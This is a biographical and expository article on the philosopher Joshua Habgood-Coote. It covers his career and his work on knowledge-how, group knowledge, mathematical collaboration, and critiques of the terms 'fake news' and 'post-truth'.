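# Joshua Habgood-Coote: career and philosophical work, from knowledge-how to deepfakes

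## Education, academic posts and fields of research

Joshua Habgood-Coote is a philosopher at the University of Leeds. He works on epistemology (the theory of knowledge), the philosophy of language and the philosophy of technology. Readers who follow artificial intelligence will most likely know him from one article in the journal *Synthese*, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023). A deepfake is a realistic fake recording made with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Some writers have predicted that deepfakes will wreck people's ability to find out what is true. Habgood-Coote thinks the more catastrophic predictions are wrong, and that worries about deepfakes are really worries about how people organise inquiry.

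As a student, Habgood-Coote worked on what it is to know how to do something, such as swim. He wrote two theses on this question before he published anything about technology.

### Knowing how, knowing that, and knowing through other people

Philosophers call knowledge of facts, such as the fact that Paris is in France, "knowing that". Knowing how to do something seems different, because you can believe that full lungs help a body float and that the front crawl needs a steady kick, and still be unable to swim. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the contrast famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Habgood-Coote's 2019 article *What's the Point of Knowing how?* opens with Ryle's complaint that theorists had studied theories and their credentials and mostly ignored what it is to know how to perform a task, although in ordinary life people care more about each other's competence.

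Habgood-Coote's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge-How: Linguistic and Philosophical Considerations* (2017), is about what it is to know how to do something. Intellectualism is the view that this is a kind of knowledge of facts. Its opponents deny this, and many of them take knowledge-how to be a kind of ability. Habgood-Coote recalls that almost every non-philosopher who heard about his work suggested that knowing how to do something is just being able to do it, or perhaps a matter of muscle memory. But a swimming teacher with both arms in plaster still knows how to swim, even though she can't do it today. He points out that most people accept cases like this, as well as cases where someone has the ability without the knowledge.

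Grammar does not settle the matter either, as Habgood-Coote's thesis shows. English uses the same verb in "Ruth knows that it is raining" and "Ruth knows how to swim". The second sentence seems to contain a question (how to swim?), which has encouraged intellectualists to treat Ruth as knowing the answer, and so knowing a fact. Habgood-Coote compares the swimming sentence across nine more languages. French and Portuguese keep the verb for knowing facts but drop the question word. Russian has a separate verb. German and Danish use a verb that can also mean "can", and one modern Greek version is literally "Ruth knows swimming". He acknowledges that the sample is small and concludes only that the linguistic picture is messy. Still, the variation makes it hard to infer a theory of skill directly from an English sentence.

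Most of his later work is in social epistemology, the study of how people gain, share and lose knowledge through other people and institutions. For example, someone who takes an antibiotic trusts the pharmacist, who trusts the doctor's prescription and the manufacturer's label, and the manufacturer relied on trials that none of them ran. She may well know that the pill will help, but she could not have worked it out alone, and if one of those people is careless or dishonest, she loses that knowledge.

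The simplest case of learning through others is testimony. Philosophers use the word for any case where you learn something because somebody tells you, not just for evidence given in court. For example, you might ask a stranger on the platform whether the Leeds train has gone and learn from her that it has.

### London and St Andrews, 2013 to 2017

Habgood-Coote's first research degree was an MPhilStud, a master's degree by thesis, at Birkbeck, University of London. The thesis was titled *Knowing How to φ and Philosophical Methodology* (2013), where φ stands for any activity. Habgood-Coote was concerned that the two sides in the knowledge-how debate did not agree on what would settle it. Intellectualists relied on results from linguistics, while other arguments relied on counterexamples. Habgood-Coote argued that neither kind of evidence was decisive and that both needed to be supplemented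 by the philosophy of mind, in particular by an account of what it is to do something intentionally.

In September 2013 he started a doctorate in the joint programme of the universities of St Andrews and Stirling in Scotland, supervised by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. The St Andrews repository's entry for his thesis lists both universities, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council as sponsor. He submitted the thesis on 24 February 2017. On 3 July 2017 the St Andrews department announced in *Congratulations Dr Habgood-Coote* that he had recently passed his viva, the oral examination for a British doctorate.

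Habgood-Coote received a PhD from St Andrews in 2017. The university gives the date of award as 8 December 2017, although PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates the dissertation 2017 and the PhD 2018.

The thesis runs to about 79,900 words in seven chapters. In the first three, Habgood-Coote weighs the linguistic evidence. In the next three, he follows the philosopher Edward Craig in asking why anybody would want a concept of knowing how. He argues that it helps people co-operate responsibly, by picking out whom they can rely on, and argues against the view that it helps them pool their skills, by picking out who can teach what. In the last chapter, he sets out his own position, the interrogative capacity view, on which knowing how to do something is a certain ability to generate answers to the question of how to do it.

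He also reports changing his mind since the Birkbeck thesis. He had expected to settle the questions of method before turning to knowledge-how itself, but he found it hard to understand method without working through particular problems in detail. His doctoral thesis therefore starts with those problems and draws its lessons about method afterwards.

Journals had accepted three of the thesis chapters by the time he finished. Three more came out in 2018 and 2019 as articles with the same titles and arguments, so only the opening survey has no obvious published counterpart. That is a lot of publications from a philosophy doctorate, and it explains why so much of his published work from those two years is about knowledge-how.

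### Bristol, 2018 to 2020

His next post was a Vice-Chancellor's Fellowship at the University of Bristol. He was there by the summer of 2018. The university's research pages list an activity of his from 27 July, "The Term 'Fake News' is Doing Great Harm", and his article *Stop talking about fake news!* (2018), which went online on 11 August. He also signed a piece for general readers, first published on the news site The Conversation, as a Vice-Chancellor's Fellow. *Group Inquiry*, which has a 2020 identifier and appeared in a 2022 issue of the journal *Erkenntnis*, still gives a Bristol address for him.

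At Bristol he wrote on a wider range of topics. In *Stop talking about fake news!*, he argues that academics and journalists should not use the phrase. *Group Inquiry* is about people who try to learn something together, and its opening examples include a corporation that knows its profits are falling and a running club that knows it has a good chance in the six-stage relays.

### Leeds, from 2021

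In 2021 Habgood-Coote moved to Leeds as a postdoctoral researcher under J. Robert G. Williams, a professor of theoretical philosophy. The date comes from the list of postdocs on the University of Leeds' page *Professor J Robert G Williams*, which misspells Habgood-Coote's name as "Hapgood-Coote", as does the European Union's research database. Williams was leading "Group Thinking: New Foundations", a project with just under €2 million from the European Research Council. According to the university's announcement, *Group Thinking*, the project was to run from March 2019 to February 2024.

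The project was about group belief and group desire. Politicians and journalists talk freely about "the will of the people" or what "ordinary people want". Williams wanted to identify the facts someone would have to check to tell whether such claims are right.

He started from a theory about individuals, which *GRoup thinking*, the project's entry in the EU database CORDIS, sets out in two steps. First, to believe or want something is to be assigned that belief or desire by the correct interpretation of you. Second, the correct interpretation is the one that makes you most responsive to reasons, given how you act and what evidence you have. Suppose a man looks at a black sky and picks up an umbrella. On this theory, he expects rain and wants to stay dry, because that interpretation makes better sense of him than one on which he expects sunshine and wants to get wet.

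Williams proposed to treat groups in the same way. On this view, if a company reads its sales figures and closes a factory, the best interpretation of that action, given the company's evidence, determines what it believes and wants. It is difficult to describe a group's actions and evidence without mentioning its beliefs and desires, but an account that relied on them would be circular. The plan therefore called for first giving a separate account of joint action and joint evidence.

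CORDIS lists four of Habgood-Coote's papers among the Group Thinking project's publications: one on how to measure knowledge, two on asking questions, and the deepfakes article. None is about group belief or desire as such. Leeds confirms the deepfakes article's link to the project in a news item, *Deepfakes: has the camera always lied?*, where it acknowledges European Research Council grant 818633. The article came out of a job that the project paid for, but it is not a finding of the project itself.

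Habgood-Coote was a Research Fellow in the spring of 2023, according to the same news item, and his contributor page at the online magazine Psyche, *Joshua Habgood-Coote*, still lists him as one. He has since become a Lecturer, according to his current University of Leeds staff profile, *Dr Joshua Habgood-Coote*. In June 2026, PhilPeople's *School of Philosophy, Religion, and History of Science* still listed his forthcoming papers under Leeds.

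### Fields of research and teaching

On that profile, Habgood-Coote says he is interested in how to think about knowledge and inquiry "given our nature as practical and social creatures". He wrote first about the practical side, in articles on knowledge-how from 2018 and 2019. His work on what groups know began to appear in 2019, and by 2023 it included a study, with Fenner Tanswell, of a famous mathematical proof that took a large collaboration to complete. His writing on misinformation and technology began with the 2018 article on fake news and later covered deepfakes (2023), social media (2024) and search engines.

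Some of his other papers apply the approach of his thesis to new topics. *What's the Point of Authors?*, which White Rose, the repository for Leeds research, dates to 2024, asks what authorship is for, as he had earlier asked of knowledge-how. Scientific papers can now have very large teams behind them, and disciplines disagree about who gets named. He distinguishes five functions of naming an author, including giving credit, with the aim of improving the practice. *Thinking Together*, also from 2024, looks at advising as a way of deliberating together. Philosophers of language had mostly asked whether advising is more like telling someone a fact or telling them what to do, but Habgood-Coote thinks the everyday category is more mixed than that.

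Habgood-Coote also has a long-running interest in questions. With Lani Watson and Dennis Whitcomb he wrote "Can a good philosophical contribution be made just by asking a question?", a paper that consists only of its title and that his Leeds profile describes as "probably the second shortest paper in philosophy". The editors of *Metaphilosophy* agreed to print it on condition that the three also publish a version of their cover letter, which became their *Commentary* (2023).

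In 2025 the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted a more conventional treatment, *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*. On what Habgood-Coote calls the default view, a person who asks a question does not know the answer, wants to know it, and directs the hearer to supply it. This fits the traveller on the platform, but it fits badly with a teacher who asks the class for the capital of Peru, someone muttering "where did I put my keys?" in an empty room, or two friends wondering aloud where they parked. Habgood-Coote suggests that to ask a question is to propose a joint inquiry, which aims at shared knowledge and which either person may complete. One result is that the rules for asking well differ from the rules for inquiring well, since asking involves somebody else.

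In *Collective action, work, and partial plans* (2025), Habgood-Coote wants to count paid work as collective action in the full sense. The American philosopher Michael Bratman separates shared co-operative activity from "prepackaged" co-operation, and on his account any co-operation with a division of labour is at best a weak form of acting together, which would exclude most jobs. Habgood-Coote draws on the idea that plans can be more or less detailed, and on the Marxian economist Harry Braverman's description of how managers following Frederick Taylor's methods split the planning of a task from its execution.

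At Leeds he teaches epistemology, philosophy of technology and applied philosophy, and leads welcome and induction. He belongs to the university's Centre for Theoretical Philosophy and edits the section on inquiry for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. He is currently writing about the ethics of skill and work, about how conversation relates to planning together, and about what he calls "question critique".

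## Knowing how to do things, alone and in groups

### Facts or abilities

The current round of the dispute about knowledge-how began in 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published *Knowing How*. *Knowing How* defends intellectualism, starting from the question contained in "knows how to swim". If Hannah knows how to swim, she knows an answer to that question. She knows of some way of swimming that it is a way in which she can swim.

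Again, you can know a fact like that and still be unable to swim. Whatever fact the intellectualist picks, it seems that somebody could know it without knowing how to do the thing. Ephraim Glick calls this the "sufficiency problem" in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015). Stanley and Williamson answer that Hannah must think of her way of swimming in a special, practical manner, with the close tie to action that first-person thoughts have. Glick argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

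On the rival view, knowing how to swim may simply be the ability to swim, or it may be a more particular ability, such as the ability to teach swimming or to act intelligently in the water. The simple version has trouble explaining people like the swimming teacher with her arms in plaster, who seems to know how to swim but can't. It also requires "knows how" to work as a single unit with "to swim" as its object, and English syntax provides evidence against that.

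In *The generality problem for intellectualism*, Habgood-Coote (2018) asks intellectualists which ways of swimming Hannah needs to know about. The problem's name comes from debates about reliabilism, roughly the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If you spot a heron through a window at dusk, the process counts as seeing, as seeing at dusk, and as seeing through glass at dusk. Some of these are more reliable than others, so we can't use the theory to decide whether you know there is a heron until somebody picks one.

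Ways of acting raise the same difficulty. Splashing about is a way of swimming, but someone who knew only that way would struggle in deep water. A technique fitted exactly to one swimmer in one calm pool is too specific, because someone could know it and still be unable to swim in waves. There may be a general method in between that a swimmer can know and apply anywhere. Habgood-Coote considers various intellectualist responses and finds none satisfactory, which leaves a gap in intellectualism that someone may yet fill.

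### An ability to answer a question

*Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* (2019) presents Habgood-Coote's own proposal, the interrogative capacity view, as a compromise. Following Glick, he separates two intellectualist claims, one about what a swimmer knows (an answer to the question of how to swim) and one about the way she knows it (as she knows any other fact). The evidence from grammar supports only the first claim. Habgood-Coote therefore keeps the intellectualist idea that knowing how involves answers to a question, but agrees with the other side that it is an ability. On his view, knowing how to swim is being able, while swimming, to come up with answers to the question of how to swim.

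This needs some tightening, because someone who has read a book on skiing can answer plenty of questions about skiing. Leaving out some technicalities, the full view is as follows:

*A person knows how to do something if and only if, in all or most of the practical situations that matter in the conversation, she can activate knowledge of a detailed answer to the question of how to do it in that situation, in the process of doing it.*

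"Activate" covers both using what you already know and finding out something new. Opening a safe may only require remembering that the code is 1234 and being able to apply it, but Ryle's mountaineer, walking over rough ground in high wind, has to work out how to walk there with each step. The view also avoids the generality problem, since the climber needs the ability to produce a specific answer for each slope rather than knowledge of one general method that fits them all.

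On Habgood-Coote's view, someone who knows how to do something doesn't have to put the answer into words. A climber may be unable to recall how to get up a wall until she has the holds in front of her. Skilled cricketers typically give a false account of how they catch a ball, but Habgood-Coote says they have the right answer while catching it. He admits that this stretches the notion of answering. A sceptic might wonder whether the notion still means much, and whether this is the old ability view restated in terms of questions. But stretching it lets him say that dogs know how to catch balls. He also sees no barrier in principle to computer programs having knowledge-how, so long as they have the basic capacities to form and carry out plans.

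Injured experts are a harder test of Habgood-Coote's view. Juliet, an experienced cyclist, loses both legs in an accident. It seems natural to say that she knows how to cycle but can't. Habgood-Coote can't simply accept both claims, because on his view someone who knows how to cycle can answer the question of how to cycle in the course of cycling, and so must be able to cycle.

He replies that the two remarks are about different situations. When we say that Juliet knows how to cycle, we have in mind normal situations, in which she has her legs and can also cycle. When we say that she can't cycle, we mean in her current situation. He argues that in her current situation she doesn't know how to cycle either, because she hasn't learnt to ride with prostheses. If you needed a rider for a para-cycling race tomorrow, it would be natural to rule Juliet out on the grounds that she doesn't know how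 to cycle.

The race example is persuasive, but the reply requires "Juliet can cycle" to have a true reading even on the day after the accident, when hardly anyone would say it. It also makes the truth of "Juliet knows how to cycle" depend partly on what the speakers are interested in. Habgood-Coote accepts this dependence and thinks we need it anyway. Someone who can only drive an automatic may count as knowing how to drive in an American conversation but not in a British one.

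Stanley and Williamson's 2016 paper on skill comes close to Habgood-Coote's position. They say that a skilled person has a disposition to gain knowledge suited to the situation, but they identify knowledge-how with the knowledge gained. He objects that such knowledge comes and goes. A swimmer lying on the sofa has no current situation in the pool to know about, but she still knows how to swim.

### What a group can know when no member does

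Organisations also seem to know how to do things. NASA knew how to build a space shuttle, although the chemist who made the fuel couldn't have designed the software. Habgood-Coote takes this example from the philosopher Alexander Bird and uses it in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* (2019) to argue against the view that a group knows something only if at least one member does. He also cites a survey in which Anna Jenkins and colleagues put a similar case to 116 people. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 6.48 that the group had the knowledge and 3.10 that any member had it.

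He explains this with the fragmented knowledge account, which holds that a group can know the answer to a question because its members know different parts of the answer. In one of his examples, there is a party at a rowing club, and each club member guards one room all night and remembers everyone who comes in. Every guest visits at least one room, but no room gets all the guests.

A smaller version of the party example has two club members and three possible guests, Tariq, Paula and Jerry. Each guest either came or didn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answers to the question of who came. All three did. The member in the kitchen met Tariq and Paula, which leaves two possibilities, since Jerry may or may not have come. The member in the hall met only Jerry, which leaves four. Only one possibility fits what both members know, so the club knows who came even though neither member does.

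If we add a fourth possible guest, Layla, who stayed at home, neither member can rule her out until they compare notes. Habgood-Coote prefers to say that the club still knows who came, because its members have the whole list between them, and that by comparing notes it also learns that the list is complete.

Simply adding up what the members know attributes too much knowledge to the group. If Allie works at NASA and knows that she left her keys in the fridge, NASA would also count as knowing where her keys are. A subtler problem arises when a string quartet has to perform a Mozart quartet from memory. The viola player and the cellist know their parts, and the first violinist has learnt both violin parts, but the second violinist hasn't learnt hers. The players have all the necessary knowledge between them, but the quartet doesn't know how to play the piece.

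Habgood-Coote therefore adds that the answer must be available for the group to act on, and available because of what the members know. What counts as available depends on the task. If the quartet only had to make a recording, the first violinist could record both parts in turn, and we might well say that the quartet knew how to play the piece. He presents this as one way for a group to know something, and leaves room for others.

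One of his examples fits the availability condition badly. Samuel Berger, a former US national security adviser, told the 9/11 commission that the FBI "didn't know what it did know" about the attackers' flight training. Habgood-Coote takes the remark to show that the bureau had the knowledge in pieces and failed to use it. But if its agents weren't sharing information, it is unclear how the answer was available to the bureau. He could reply that availability depends on how a group behaves when it works as its constitution requires, and that a properly working FBI would have put the pieces together. That would make the example fit, but it would also make the condition much easier to satisfy.

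In 2014, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey published two objections to this kind of group knowledge, aimed at Bird's account. The first relies on the principle that if you know something, you may reasonably act on it. Groups act only through their members, and in some of Bird's cases no member is in a position to act on what the group supposedly knows. Habgood-Coote answers that an action is reasonable when it expresses the knowledge. A club member who correctly guesses the guest list and announces it on the club's behalf acts badly, because her guess doesn't draw on what the club knows, but she would do nothing wrong if she collected everybody's lists first.

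Lackey also points out that every member might believe the opposite of what the group is supposed to know. Habgood-Coote says that false beliefs can destroy a group's knowledge either by undermining the piece of knowledge that one member holds or by leading the members to stop the group from acting on the truth. If all the rowers wrongly think that four guests came, they may block a correct report that names three. Where neither happens, he accepts that a group can know something that all its members believe to be false, which anyone who shares Lackey's intuitions will find implausible.

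The wider dispute continues. Jesper Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, describes a division between "deflationists" and "inflationists". Deflationists think that a group knows something if and only if at least most of its members do, which implies that the rowing club doesn't know who came to its party. Inflationists think that some group knowledge goes beyond what any member knows.

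### Groups that know how, and groups that find out

Historians and sociologists often explain events by what a group knew how to do. According to the historian Mar Hicks, Britain's computing industry fell behind Silicon Valley because in the 1960s the country replaced a largely female workforce with male managers, and lost the knowledge those women had built up. Habgood-Coote, in *Collective Practical Knowledge is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity* (2022), wants an account that can support explanations like this, and gets one by joining his two earlier ideas. A group knows how to do something when three conditions hold:

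- some of its members can answer, on the fly, parts of the question "how can we do this?";
- between them, their answers add up to a complete one;
- they can exercise these abilities together while doing the thing.

The word "we" makes the question about the group. Nobody knows how to surround a building alone, but each member of a university department might know a way for the department to do it. The question also covers co-ordination. The people designing a shuttle's fuselage have to take account of the fuel the chemists have chosen, so "how can we build a shuttle?" includes questions about how the parts of the job fit together.

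The quartet fails the third condition. In 2019 Habgood-Coote explained that case by appealing to a general link between knowledge and action. He now explains it through his view of knowledge-how itself. If knowing how to do something is an ability that people exercise while doing it, a group that can't exercise that ability together doesn't have it.

Habgood-Coote thinks that rival accounts focus too much on small, close-knit groups. Jonathan Birch's account of joint know-how, for example, requires each partner to help the other co-ordinate, and to watch the other and adjust, as two rowers do. Two people who tape a line down the middle of a room and paint half each don't have joint know-how on this account. Birch acknowledges that it doesn't cover a case like Apple knowing how to make large profits. Habgood-Coote wants to include big companies and even loose political movements. On a production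 line, the designers have settled how the jobs fit together, so the workers can do their jobs without knowing in detail what their colleagues are doing.

These papers are mostly about knowledge that a group already has, which its members need not have acquired together. NASA, for example, could have hired a team of self-taught specialists. In *Group Inquiry* (2022), Habgood-Coote turns to how groups acquire knowledge, as the large collaborations that study the Higgs boson do. He argues that existing theories of group action don't account well for activity on this scale, and offers a more minimal one. He also compares inquiry to conversation. People in conversation often approach a big question through smaller ones, and a research team can do the same while giving the smaller questions to different people.

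### A proof that no one has read in full

In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell look for group knowledge in mathematics, partly because the popular picture of the mathematician as a lone genius makes it seem an unlikely place to find it. Their case is the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a "group" is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into another, subject to a few rules. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, rather as primes are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three families or is one of 26 exceptions, called "sporadic" groups.

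They rely on Alma Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012) for the history. More than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof over three decades. When they declared it complete in 1981, it filled 5,000 to 10,000 pages across 300 to 500 articles.

No single person can check this proof in full, although philosophers have tended to describe a proof as something that one competent reader could survey, check and find convincing. Paul Fong, who reviewed one 260-page instalment, admitted that he hadn't read or followed all the details. Daniel Gorenstein, the nearest thing the project had to a manager, made a similar admission about another paper. Colleagues accepted such results partly because they trusted the people who wrote them. The papers also contained many mistakes, which the mathematicians excused as "local" errors that experts could repair with known techniques.

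Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this property "fixability" and point out that it belongs to a community. No single mathematician could repair the whole proof, because it covers too many areas. They also worry that nobody has drawn a clear line between local errors and serious ones.

Mathematicians argued that if everyone had missed a sporadic group, one of the many people looking would have found it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this kind of reasoning, which we also use when we conclude that no war has broken out because we would have heard. It works only if people are looking, are good at finding what they look for, and report what they find. The mathematicians' argument is weaker because they don't systematically publish errors.

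It would also have misled people in 1980. A large part of the proof was still missing, and two mathematicians supplied it in 2004 in a monograph of about 1,000 pages. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that experts in 1980 may have had good reason to believe the proof was free of errors but couldn't have known it, and they leave open whether anyone knows it today.

They argue that the community of group theorists knows the proof itself, in fragments. Each contributor understood their own part, and a few people at the centre knew how the parts connected. An outsider can still learn from this community that the theorem is true, just as most of us know about the Higgs boson by relying on CERN. They call their picture of mathematical knowledge "essentially and ineliminably social".

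The case supports the fragmented knowledge account fairly well, but it also raises a problem for it. Several contributors, including Gorenstein, had died by 2004, so there may have been parts of the proof that no living person understood. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that in that case we should count the dead as part of the community. But elsewhere in the same article they take seriously the fear that the proof could be "uninvented" as the people with the unwritten skills die, and it is hard to see how the community could lose its knowledge in this way if the dead still count. The mathematicians themselves have been more concerned. Since the early 1980s a small team has been writing a second, shorter version of the proof, and eight of a planned eleven volumes had appeared by the time of the article.

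### Work and lost skills

Habgood-Coote's recent interest in work and skill extends to AI. On 3 November 2025 he wrote a series of Bluesky posts criticizing an essay on AI and the loss of skills. Habgood-Coote (2025) objected that the "routine" parts of academic work that AI might take over are thousands of people's jobs, and that the essay raised the politics of this only as an abstract worry before setting it aside. He also pointed to the large sociological literature of the 1980s on deskilling, which responded to a Marxian economist's claim that work gets worse under capitalism. He presumably meant Harry Braverman, whom he draws on in his 2025 paper on work. He also hypothesized that when employers break a job into simpler tasks, they often fire relatively well-paid white men and hire women and people from minority groups for less money, though he said he didn't know whether this was true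 of the essay's examples.

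## Fake news, social media and search engines

Habgood-Coote began writing about public information in 2018, while he was at Bristol. Since the US presidential election of 2016, academics in half a dozen fields had published work about "fake news" and "post-truth". He agreed that democracies have serious problems with knowledge, but thought these terms were a bad way to describe them. *Stop talking about fake news!*, published in the journal *Inquiry* in 2019, contains three arguments for dropping both terms. In a newspaper-style version from July 2018, he says his preferred diagnosis is that "fake news" has no meaning at all, but in the academic article he treats this only as a possibility to take very seriously.

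He offers this as advice, in the tone of "be careful cycling in London!", and says he has no right to ban words.

Two replies came out in 2019. In *Why we should keep talking about fake news*, Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken argue that nobody has yet given sufficient reason to abandon the term. In *“Fake News” and Conceptual Ethics*, Brown argues that academics and journalists can keep using it if they take care. Habgood-Coote answered both in *Fake News, Conceptual Engineering, and Linguistic Resistance*, which *Inquiry* printed in 2022. The exchange covers only "fake news", because nobody had yet defended "post-truth".

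### Does "fake news" mean anything?

The first argument starts from the premise that we shouldn't use a term with serious defects of meaning in serious discussion unless we need it. Habgood-Coote argues that "fake news" has such defects. Writers usually introduce it with lurid examples from 2016, such as the report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, but he can't tell from these whether the term also covers satire, WhatsApp messages, or true stories spread out of malice. The published definitions disagree. One counts any false news as fake news, another also requires that its makers intend to deceive people for money, and a third counts whatever comes from a fake source.

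Philosophers disagree about whether a word gets its meaning from what speakers believe about it, how experts use it, or how somebody first introduced it. Habgood-Coote argues that "fake news" fails to get a meaning on any of these theories. Speakers have conflicting beliefs about it, and so do experts. To see how the phrase was introduced, he looks at a 2014 tweet by Craig Silverman, a journalist who helped popularise it. Silverman was complaining about a "fake news site" that had reported that a Texas town was under quarantine for Ebola, and he later explained that by "fake news" he meant stories that are completely false and spread for profit. But the Ebola story correctly said that the town is about 70 miles from Dallas, so it wasn't completely false. Complete falsity is a demanding test, since almost every hoax contains some true sentences.

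He also considers two milder diagnoses. The phrase might change its meaning with context, as "I" does, or people might be using it to argue about what it should mean. Either would still be a problem, because two people could think they disagree about the news when they only disagree about what the phrase means.

Brown objects that "socialist", "neoliberal" and "sexual harassment" are also contested, and we don't give them up. By Habgood-Coote's account, Pepp and colleagues make the same point with "spousal abuse" and "insider trading". Both Brown and Pepp's group add that new words need time to settle. Brown thinks "fake news" is already settling, since philosophers, political scientists and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* have converged on the idea that fake news imitates real news.

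Habgood-Coote replies that the difference is one of degree. He says we all know that spousal abuse happens between partners, even if we can't say exactly which behaviour counts, but "fake news" has no such core. He finds three ideas behind the talk of imitation: sites that mimic news sites, stories that readers mistake for news, and stories that somebody passes off as news to deceive. He also sees no contradiction in saying that the BBC is a real news institution that keeps putting out fake news.

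Brown has the stronger argument about how academics use the term. All three ideas involve something passing for journalism when it isn't, and this shared core is about as definite as the one Habgood-Coote grants to "spousal abuse". But agreement among academics doesn't determine what everybody else means. When Trump calls CNN fake news, he isn't accusing it of imitating a news network. Even Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken, who set out to define the term in *What's New About Fake News?*, say there that people have applied it so broadly that it risks becoming meaningless.

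### Do we need the term?

Habgood-Coote's second argument is that giving "fake news" a clear definition isn't worth the trouble. English already has "lie", "misleading", "biased", "propaganda" and "bullshit", which philosophers use for speech made without regard for the truth. Changing what a word means is also slow. Activists began to reclaim "queer" in the late 1980s, and he isn't sure they have finished. And because the public has attached so much of its anxiety to "fake news", whoever settles its definition also decides which problem gets the attention. If it comes to mean false stories, for example, biased coverage and the economics of the internet may be neglected.

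Brown has three replies. First, none of the older words captures the imitation of news. Second, Habgood-Coote's second argument conflicts with his first, because if we don't know what "fake news" means, we can't know that it means the same as something else. Third, "propaganda" has at least as many rival definitions as "fake news". Habgood-Coote says which one he is using, and people who write about fake news could do the same.

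Habgood-Coote agrees that we may well need words for the ways websites mislead people about what they are, but he thinks we need several, and that inventing them would be easier than fixing this one. He replies to the charge of inconsistency that we can look at what speakers are trying to say and check whether other words would do. He also withdraws the claim that we should drop a word just because it is unnecessary, since a spare synonym does no harm. On his revised view, the fact that a word is unnecessary only removes an excuse for keeping it if it has other faults. He doesn't address Brown's comparison with "propaganda", which I think is the best of the three.

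He also has a new worry, which he names after the enclosure of common land in England. If the topic is "fake news", computer scientists and the people who design social media platforms count as the experts, and scholars who have long studied how false information harms minorities are excluded.

### Political misuse

The third argument's premises are that we should never use an unnecessary term that has bad political effects, and that "fake news" has such effects. The rule covers jokes too, because joking with the phrase helps to normalize it.

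Habgood-Coote notes that Myanmar's government and military used the phrase "fake news" to dismiss reports of the genocide of the Rohingya, and that Bashar al-Assad used it against Amnesty International's reports of deaths in a Syrian military prison. Governments in Kenya, Malaysia, Russia and elsewhere have cited fake news to justify censorship. He classes such uses as what the philosopher Jason Stanley calls undermining propaganda, which appeals to an ideal while eroding it. Someone who calls a report "fake news" seems to be defending truth, but is telling people to distrust the press. The vagueness of the phrase helps, because nobody can prove the accusation wrong.

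Habgood-Coote compares the term "fake news" with *Lügenpresse* ("lying press"), a German term that the Nazis used against newspapers. The far right revived *Lügenpresse* in 2014, and a German language association named it the non-word of the year. Collins Dictionary made "fake news" its word of the year in 2017.

More controversially, he thinks that well-meaning users of "fake news" also do harm, by making a demagogue's phrase respectable and by evoking an exaggerated story about media manipulation. Brown wants evidence for this. A journal article about who is legally responsible for fake news hardly encourages readers to distrust all newspapers. Both replies also object that the argument would rule out too many words, since politicians also use "socialist", "biased" and "lying" as weapons. Habgood-Coote reports that Pepp and colleagues add a further objection, that opponents could take over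 each replacement term in turn.

Habgood-Coote answers that we should give up only words that opponents have already captured and that do a lot of damage. He accepts that we may have to do this repeatedly, because political resistance sometimes means having the same fight again. He offers two examples as evidence about well-meaning users of the phrase "fake news". *The Science of Fake News*, a 2018 article in the journal *Science*, discusses policies against fake news although it cites an estimate that the average American came across only one to three fake stories in the month before the 2016 election. The other example is a report by the US broadcaster NPR, which concludes from the case of one gunman in a Washington pizzeria that fake news is a big problem. Habgood-Coote suspects that the phrase makes such weak arguments seem convincing.

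He admits that two examples don't settle the matter. They also don't show that the phrase is to blame, since the same writers might have argued just as badly about "misinformation". So Brown's demand for evidence hasn't been met, and it remains unclear how much damage a word must do before we should stop using it. The case against demagogues' own use of the phrase is much stronger, and Brown agrees that Trump's angry tweets legitimize attacks on journalism.

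Others have gone as far as Habgood-Coote or further. Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With ‘Fake News’*, says that the threat to democracy is the term itself, whose function is to serve the powerful by restricting what people may say. In media research, Krämer (2021) makes a similar appeal in *Stop studying “fake news”*.

### The post-truth narrative

Habgood-Coote thinks "post-truth" is just as unclear. Some writers define the post-truth era as one in which emotion sways the public more than facts do, others as one full of bullshit, and others as one in which people no longer value truth or even believe in it. They also disagree about when it began. Proposed starting points include Trump's claims about the crowd at his inauguration, the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, and Watergate.

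The phrase also comes with the post-truth narrative, which he called the "return to norms" narrative in 2018. He finds it in popular books by Matthew d'Ancona, James Ball and others. According to this narrative, lies and nonsense have overrun Western democracies because people recently stopped living up to the standards of honesty and reasonableness that used to govern public life, and the cure is to return to those standards.

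His first objection is that the history is false. Politicians have always lied, and newspapers have always had an incentive to print what sells. Oppressed groups have long been the targets of large-scale lies, with little chance to answer them in public. He thinks the only new thing is that white middle-class liberals now find it hard to get a hearing. Treating the problem as unprecedented also stops us from learning from the past.

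Habgood-Coote also objects that the books offer only remedies that restore the old order. They recommend more critical thinking, more fact-checking, better leaders and renewed trust in traditional news organisations. They leave out public ownership of social media, breaking up the big technology companies, and giving marginalised groups more control over how they appear online. He wouldn't rule out the books' recommendations, but he mocks the authors as "centrist dads", well-meaning men whose proposals always lean towards the status quo.

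Habgood-Coote's historical evidence is weaker than his argument needs, because public life may have become less truthful even if there was never a golden age, and he doesn't compare how much politicians lied in different decades. The objection to the remedies still holds, because a decline wouldn't show that the old institutions are the best cure. He later applied the same critique to alarm about deepfakes.

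### Is social media a special case?

Habgood-Coote also criticises stories about sudden change in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Social Epistemology*. He rejects both the view of 1990s enthusiasts that the internet would make public debate more democratic and the tendency of critics since 2016 to treat social media as a unique source of misinformation. He objects that both views discourage us from comparing social media with newspapers and other ways of sharing knowledge, which have problems of their own.

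He proposes judging all of them by whether they improve individual users' beliefs, whether the network as a whole is good at finding the truth, and whether they treat people justly as sources and recipients of knowledge. These three standards can conflict.

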